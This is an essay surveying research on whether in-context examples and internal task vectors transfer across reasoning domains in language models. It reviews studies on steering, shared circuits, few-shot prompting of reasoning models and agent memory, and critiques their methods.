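Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried to isolate what demonstrations add to a model's internal state. They gave a model demonstrations such as "lime → green, plum → purple" and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow of the prompt. They then inserted that state while the model processed a new word with no demonstrations. The model still did the demonstrated task, with 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had when the demonstrations were in the prompt. When the prompt demonstrated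 a different task, the model mostly did the task the inserted state came from.

So a single hidden state can replace a set of demonstrations. But each task had its own vector, and the experiments didn't test whether one task's vector helps with another. The tasks were also simple word tasks, so it's unclear whether one vector could encode a method for multi-step reasoning.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry the information about which task to perform. For example, adding the heads' average output on antonym prompts to the hidden state made the model produce antonyms, even in ordinary sentences with no list of examples. The same heads served many tasks but produced different vectors for different tasks. The tasks therefore shared a way of conveying which one to perform, which is compatible with all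 three views.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, found that the function vector for a concept also depends on format, changing when the question becomes multiple choice. They searched for attention heads that represent a concept the same way in both formats, and found some for verbal concepts such as "antonym". The "concept vectors" from these heads can steer the model's answers, but a model may form the right one and still answer wrongly.

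The team found no consistent vector for "previous" or "next". This is a problem for the structure view, because ordering puzzles depend on such relations. The common representations the team did find held across formats of one concept, but not across domains of reasoning.

### Steering with borrowed demonstrations

Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, did test vectors across tasks. They ran 20 questions from a source task with and without demonstrations and averaged the difference in the final token's hidden state at one layer $L$:

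$$C_L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A_L(\text{with demonstrations}_i)-A_L(\text{without}_i)\big).$$

They then added $C_L$ to the hidden state while the model answered a question from another task. The new prompt contained no demonstrations, so the model had no labels from the source task to copy. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven source tasks. MedMCQA consists of medical exam questions, and Social-i-QA consists of questions about social situations.

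| Target | Zero-shot | Similar demonstrations from the source | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 79.4 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Financial-Phrasebank | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| MedMCQA | 53.8 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| SciQ | 91.2 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Social-i-QA | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

Steering beat zero-shot prompting in all 35 source-target pairs. Its average gain was almost 4 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary demonstrations. The difference was even larger across languages. When the model judged English product reviews, Chinese demonstrations lowered its accuracy from 76.0% to 38.0%, while steering with a vector from the same Chinese source raised it to 87.0%.

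The source hardly mattered for some targets. On SciQ, the best and worst sources differed by 0.8 points, or 4 questions out of 500. SciQ, a science test, gained 3.8 points from another science test and 3.2 from film reviews. That gap should be clearly larger if the vectors carried reasoning structure. They seem more likely to convey mainly something common to all demonstrations, such as "answer briefly with one of the options", as the format view predicts.

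Tang and colleagues describe the changes that demonstrations cause in a model's hidden states as "nearly parallel" across tasks. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which reduces the hidden states to two dimensions. t-SNE keeps similar points together but distorts directions and long distances, so lines that are parallel in the plot needn't be parallel in the model. Measuring the angles between the original vectors would be a better test. The team also used a validation set to choose the layer for steering. If that set contained labelled target questions, steering used information that was unavailable to the other methods.

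All of these tasks were question answering or classification. The results show that fairly different tasks share internal mechanisms, but none of these tasks needs a chain of arithmetic or logical steps.

### Abstract variables

The best mechanistic support for the structure view comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They studied how models complete patterns such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. For example, after "dax wug dax" and "lorp minch lorp", a model should complete "tiv sark" with "tiv".

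The team describes a process in three stages. Attention heads in early layers convert words into abstract variables, so that "dax" and "lorp" both become something like A. Heads in middle layers predict which variable comes next in the pattern. Heads in later layers then retrieve the word that this variable stands for in the current example.

A mechanism like this could carry a pattern from one subject to another, since its middle stage doesn't depend on the words. But the examples all followed the same very simple rule in the same layout, with different words. To apply a pattern from the seats problem to the question about Iris, the model would have to treat a multiplication and a rule about badges as the same kind of step, which requires much more abstraction than treating "dax" and "lorp" as the same variable.

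### Circuits for arithmetic

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that seems responsible for its behaviour on a task. Arithmetic appears to have one that works across formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the most important neurons for symbolic sums, computer code and word problems, using the Jaccard overlap:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

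The equivalent measure for all three formats peaked at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and then fell as the sets grew. The top neurons therefore form a small core shared across arithmetic formats, while lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. This is evidence of sharing within arithmetic, not between arithmetic and logic.

The overlap is smaller between domains. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that grammar and arithmetic tasks in Google's Gemma-9B shared about 20% of their attention heads when the sets included weaker heads, but shared very few of the strongest ones.

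*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares the circuits models use to parse sentences and arithmetic expressions, both of which have parts nested inside other parts. The circuits sometimes looked similar, but neither circuit worked well on the other task. A model can evidently use different components for two tasks even when the tasks have a similar structure.

### Arithmetic and logic together

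*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence that arithmetic and logic might share neurons. The researchers tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They paired each question with a slightly changed version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. To score each feed-forward neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two versions by its estimated influence on the answer. They then compared the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons for each task.

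Pairs of formal reasoning tasks had an average neuron overlap of 14.2%, compared with 3.1% between formal tasks and those in other domains. For two sets of 1,500 neurons, these percentages correspond to about 370 and 90 shared neurons, respectively. Disabling the top neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy by an average of 32.0 points on other formal tasks, but by only 3.0 points on tasks in other domains.

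"Formal reasoning" combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks with code or simple algorithms. Of the 190 possible pairs of tasks, only 36 pair arithmetic with logic. If those 36 overlapped by 3%, the other 154 would need to average only 16.8% to produce the reported figure. So the average is compatible with arithmetic and logic sharing no more than arithmetic and social reasoning do.

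The logic tasks are also a doubtful test of deduction. In three of the four, the twin question keeps the premises and only changes "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" The method finds neurons that respond to the difference between twins, so it may pick out neurons that handle this switch rather than neurons used for deduction. In the arithmetic tasks, the twin changes a number, so the model has to calculate a new result.

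Han and colleagues disabled neurons by setting them to their values from the twin question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they used average values instead in one model, performance on other formal tasks dropped by 8.0 points rather than 32.9. This was still much larger than the 0.6-point drop in other domains, so formal tasks do seem to share these neurons, but the original method exaggerates how much the tasks depend on them.

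They measured the neurons just before the model gave a short answer without written reasoning. The structure view is about how one written step leads to the next, and the neurons responsible for that might not appear in such a test.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compare arithmetic and logic directly. Their six tasks include two-digit addition and Boolean logic, such as evaluating "true and (false or true)". From each of five models of up to 4 billion parameters, they extracted circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and circuits made of individual neurons.

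Different tasks appear to share mechanisms when circuits are made of whole components, but not when they are made of individual neurons. With whole components, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 56% under the main extraction method, and ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. With individual neurons, overlap was near zero for almost every pair of tasks, including addition and Boolean logic. The only clear exception was the easy and hard halves of the same science test.

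The high overlap between components is weak evidence of shared reasoning, because it also appears between tasks as different as addition and science questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies for treating shared components as signs of a shared algorithm. If ablating a component ruins performance on both addition and logic, it may also ruin performance on every other task.

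But the near-zero overlap between neurons doesn't prove that addition and logic use separate mechanisms, since the circuits varied widely even between examples of the same task. The neurons shared by at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. Four of the five models were also poor at Boolean logic, scoring 57 to 72% where guessing would get about half right, so they may not have had much of a mechanism for logic.

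The circuit found also depends on the extraction method. Two methods applied to the same task produced component circuits that overlapped by only 23%, less than half the overlap that one of the methods found between different tasks.

### A separate reasoning module

Whatever existing models share between domains, it is possible to build a shared mechanism deliberately. Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *TART*, argue that language models often represent examples well but are poor at drawing conclusions from those representations. They trained a small separate transformer to do that part, using only artificial classification problems. In each one, a hidden list of weights $w$ determines the label of an input $x$:

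$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}.$$

The module learns to infer the labels of new inputs from labelled examples. For real text, it takes a language model's vectors for the labelled examples and the new question, then predicts the label. Neither the module nor the language model needs further training for the new task. The same module worked with several language models and with models for images and sound. On RAFT, a set of practical text-classification tasks, a model with 125 million parameters scored higher with the module than a model with 176 billion.

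TART shows that a procedure for learning from examples can work across very different subjects, even when trained on no real text. But its "reasoning" only separates two classes, without a chain of steps. It also still needs labelled examples from the target task, so solved arithmetic problems would not help it answer questions in formal logic.

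## Whether examples still help models trained to reason

Most tests of transfer between domains have used fairly small open models. Liu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, far below the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two seem to have no published scores on the six test sets, but they very probably solve nearly all of the problems. DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1 already scored 97.3% on MATH-500, which is much harder than GSM8K (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Examples can hardly raise scores that are already close to 100%, so finding out whether they still help requires harder problems.

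### Examples from the same test

An example from the same test shares its subject, format and procedures with the question, so it should help more than one from another domain. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Xiang Cheng and colleagues compared such examples with zero-shot prompting on GSM8K and MATH. They used instruction-trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, none of them reasoning models. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

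After the team corrected the usual scoring script for GSM8K, zero-shot prompting matched or beat prompting with eight examples in most cases, whichever of seven methods chose the examples. Examples had seemed to help because the original script took the last number in a response as the answer. It misread many boxed answers, and examples led the models to end their responses in a way it could read. Examples still helped weak or old models such as Llama 3.2 1B and LLaMA-2 7B. For stronger models, the team concludes that examples mainly align the answer format, much as Kojima and colleagues had suspected in 2022.

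Better examples made little difference. Examples with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than traditional ones but seldom beat zero-shot prompting. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely affected Qwen2.5-72B's performance, and the researchers infer that strong models largely ignore their examples.

The error counts complicate that inference. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 mistakes zero-shot and 182 with eight examples, but it missed only 91 of the same questions both times. With the examples, it corrected 92 answers and got 91 others wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Any change to a prompt can alter a long solution, so this doesn't show that the model used the examples' content. But the paired standard error is about one percentage point, so the comparison could have missed a real gain of a point or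 two.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on GSM8K in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They used three older models, including Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics. The last two rows give the best result obtained with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 examples.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
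| Question with "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own correct solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

GSM8K's examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points, while examples with Mathstral's own solutions barely lowered it. The style of GSM8K's short solutions evidently caused the drop. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an example shows a model how to reason but also distracts it by making it adapt to an unfamiliar style, so a model that no longer needs the guidance is only distracted. However, they overstate the loss for Qwen2.5. Their text gives its best score with GSM8K examples as 83.4%, but their table includes a score of 87.6%.

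Their results also show how easily a change in answer format can be mistaken for better problem solving. With one GSM8K example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a script searched for GSM8K's own answer marker, and 86.9% when the team asked the model to restate its answer as a number. With 16 examples, the two scores were 81.1% and 84.5%. Someone who used only the script would have seen a gain of 78 points from adding examples, although the solutions had become slightly worse.

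If examples from the same test don't help, examples from another domain can help little, since they share less with the question. They could still do better than in-domain examples if the in-domain ones combine a useful method with a harmful style. That may have happened with Gemma3-27B on GSM8K, where logic examples did better than GSM8K's own, but only because GSM8K's lowered the zero-shot score and the logic examples left it roughly unchanged.

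### What developers recommend

DeepSeek's paper on R1 warns that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, but gives no figures for this claim. It advises users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format instead of giving examples.

The warning doesn't hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.8% zero-shot to 91.3% with 30 examples. The examples probably gave R1 information it couldn't have worked out by reasoning, since a review doesn't show exactly where one level ends and the next begins. Problems in arithmetic or logic, by contrast, usually contain everything needed to solve them.

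OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for models such as o3 and o4-mini, gives milder advice. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says that reasoning models often don't need examples and that users should try a prompt without them first.

Anthropic is more positive about examples. Its *Prompting best practices* recommends them as a reliable way to steer format, tone and structure, and says that a few good ones improve accuracy and consistency. The current version, which covers Claude Fable 5.2, still includes examples among its techniques. An older page, *extended thinking tips*, says that Claude can follow the pattern of reasoning in an example but may do better when left to reason in its own way.

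This advice is less contradictory than it sounds, because a user may want examples to show a particular layout even when the model needs no help solving the problem. Anthropic tells users to choose examples that closely match their use case, and none of the advice recommends using examples from another domain.

### Why examples can hurt a reasoning model

Two studies of reasoning models reach opposite conclusions. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1, along with two community models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 32B model solved 3 problems from the question alone, 17 after one worked example and 13 after five. Across six math tests, adding either examples or "Let's think step by step" improved accuracy in 72% of cases.

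The zero-shot scores look too low, though. The 14B model solved only 2 of the 30 problems, whereas in *From Harm to Help* the same model averaged 50% on AIME 2025 without examples. Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding and a bare "Question:" and "Answer:" layout. With this setup and no examples, the 32B model wrote an average of 414 second thoughts per problem, such as "Wait, let me check", which suggests it often got stuck in a loop. Five examples reduced that average to 2.6, so they may have helped mainly by stopping the loops.

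Results from one of the DeepSeek models support this explanation. The model was built on Llama, and its prompts used the headings "User:" and "Assistant:". Its starting score was reasonable, and examples no longer helped. It solved 11 of the AIME problems from the question alone but only 7 after five examples, and examples also lowered its GSM8K score by 9 points.

*From Harm to Help* used much longer examples. For each question, it retrieved similar problems from a bank of 114,000, each with a full reasoning trace written by R1. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. Some of the models had learned to reason from R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their lower accuracy.

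The team blames two faults. A model may treat a new problem as the same as one that merely looks like it, or it may fail to extract a useful strategy and apply it. The earlier question about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22 is weak evidence for the first fault. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18.

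The model is right that both sums are 18, though the team counts this as misguided copying from the example. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. They add up to 36, so their difference must be even, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would make one sum 7, but four different digits from this range add up to at least 10. If the model's final answer was wrong, the mistake was somewhere else.

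The case of the forbidden pairs is stronger evidence for the second fault. The question asks how many ways 8 people can choose from a row of 16 chairs if nobody may have neighbours on both sides. A good start would have been to list the forbidden groups of three chairs, as the example had listed pairs. Instead, the model assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be taken. That rule allows 9 choices, but the real one allows 2,907. The model may even have borrowed its stricter rule from the example.

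Length could also be a cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 prioritizes material in the prompt over its own knowledge when the two conflict, and that very long inputs can overwhelm it. Short examples carry a different risk. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on base models (models before instruction training), notes that examples can limit how long a model reasons, so the developers use none on harder problems.

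Examples from other domains could help separate these causes. If surface likeness misleads the model, an example from a distant domain should do less harm than a close one, but if length is the problem, a distant example of the same length should do just as much harm. The team retrieved only similar problems, so its results can't distinguish between the two causes.

### Turning examples into advice

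To avoid both faults, *From Harm to Help* converts each example into general advice. The model first compares the example's question with the new one, then uses that comparison to pick out the parts of the example's reasoning that should carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem with only this analysis in the prompt, so it can't copy steps from the example. A longer version adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

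The method takes more computation than a single answer. A fairer comparison is with voting, where the model attempts the problem several times without examples and the most common answer wins. These are the percentages correct on AIME 2025:

| Model | Single answer | Advice | Vote of 3 | Advice with revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
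| R1-distilled 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

Advice clearly beats a single answer, but it beats a vote among three answers by only 2, 4 and 3 answers out of 150 on the three models. A vote among 32, which the team considers roughly comparable in computation to advice with revision, does slightly better on all three. On GPQA Diamond, advice with revision beat the larger vote on two of the three models, by at most 2.7 points. Extra computation could therefore account for most of the gain. Turning examples into advice does at least seem to remove the harm, so it might be a sensible way to use borrowed examples, but the team didn't test examples from distant domains.

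### Memories from other tasks

Many systems already rely on written advice. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands and reading the results. Its developers can save records of past work, or lessons drawn from them, and put the relevant ones in the prompt for a new task.

Such a memory can state a lesson directly, with no answer for the model to copy. With a worked example, the model has to infer the lesson from the solution. The hall seats problem, for instance, never mentions that each step should use the last result. A memory can also contain facts about the working environment, such as which commands fail, that have nothing to do with reasoning.

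In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by comparing an agent's performance with and without memories from other benchmarks. They used six coding benchmarks, from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research, and gave the agent three of these memories for each task. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5-mini's scores are consistent with 491 tasks.

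| Memory from other benchmarks | Tasks solved | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 52.3 |
| Full record of commands and results | 262 | 53.4 |
| Reusable sequences of commands | 264 | 53.8 |
| Summaries of what happened and why | 268 | 54.6 |
| General insights | 275 | 56.0 |

Insights added 3.7 points with one model, and 2.6 and 1.8 with two others. These gains are small, and the standard error for separate samples of this size would be about 3.2 points, though a paired test might be more favourable. Seven of the 18 extra tasks came from one benchmark on reproducing scientific results.

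Full records were the least useful kind of memory and lowered the score on two benchmarks. In one failure, an agent applied an R routine for writing files to a C++ task. The more general the memory, the better it transferred, which fits the idea that specific details distract a model.

The transferred knowledge was mostly good working habits, such as inspecting the files first, making small changes and testing them before submitting. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the tasks that were solved with memory but not without it, and strategies for the algorithm itself accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. A fixed instruction to inspect, edit and test might have done as well as any retrieved memory, just as "Let's think step by step" once beat borrowed examples, but the study didn't include that comparison. Its domains are also similar, since every task involves code.

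Results with other agents are mixed:

- *Household tasks to science experiments.* *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) tests a controller that learns how an agent should use its memory. After training in a simulated household and no further learning, it scored 35.0% on a science simulation, compared with 28.0% without memory. An ordinary memory system without the controller reached 34.0%, so the transferred part added one point. On a set of formal planning problems, the transferred controller added nothing.
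- *One user's tasks to another's.* *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports moderate gains for a tool-using agent when it received memories from a user whose tasks had little overlap with the current ones.
- *One driving setting to another.* In *REINS* (2026), a system for planning a car's path started badly with rules from a different setting. At first it had to fall back on a new call to its model 86.2% of the time, and it couldn't recover if the rules stayed frozen.

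Material written for the task can help much more. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes an early version of *SkillsBench* (2026), in which experts' written instructions raised the average pass rate on 86 tasks from 24.3% to 40.6%. Kim's team used different tasks, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But the 16-point gain shows that agents can use written guidance well when it contains what they lack.

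### Two explanations for a zero gain

When borrowed examples add nothing, the model may already have the skill they demonstrate, or it may lack the skill and be unable to learn it from them. If it already has the skill, examples might start to help again on problems that go beyond it, but if it can't learn from the examples, harder problems won't change that.

Strong models can learn from examples of the same task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) describes a puzzle in which words occupy positions in a hidden network and the model has to name the word two steps to the right. With written reasoning suppressed, GPT-6.1-Terra clearly improved with examples, scoring over 80% after 32 of them. This result does not show whether such a model could learn the same thing from a puzzle in another domain.

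Answering it requires three scores on the target: zero-shot ($A_0$), with examples from the target's own domain ($A_T$) and with borrowed examples ($A_S$). The share of the available benefit that transfers is

$$\text{share}=\frac{A_S-A_0}{A_T-A_0}.$$

If the scores are 30%, 80% and 55%, half of the benefit transfers. When $A_T$ is close to $A_0$, as for strong models on GSM8K, the fraction is meaningless. The possible results have different explanations:

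| Zero-shot | Own-domain examples | Borrowed examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The model already has the skill |
| Low | Low | Low | The model can't learn the skill from examples, or the examples don't show it |
| Low | High | Low | The model can learn from examples, but not across domains |
| Low | High | High | Something transfers |

A suitable target therefore has to be hard without examples and much easier with the right ones. *CL-bench* (2026) is a good candidate. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long documents, and solving them takes knowledge that models can't have seen in training. When the benchmark was released, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve more elaborate methods did little better than giving the model the full document, so the difficulty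 isn't just a matter of prompting.

Each document has almost four tasks on average, so a researcher could use one solved task as a same-domain example for another. A second prompt would use an example from a document on a different subject whose rules call for the same sequence of steps, and a third would use an equally long solution with a different sequence. All three examples should have the same answer format. Each task also has about 17 grading criteria, so the researcher could tell whether an example improved the reasoning or only the presentation. Models have advanced since GPT-5.1, so the researcher would first need to check that the tasks are still hard for current models.
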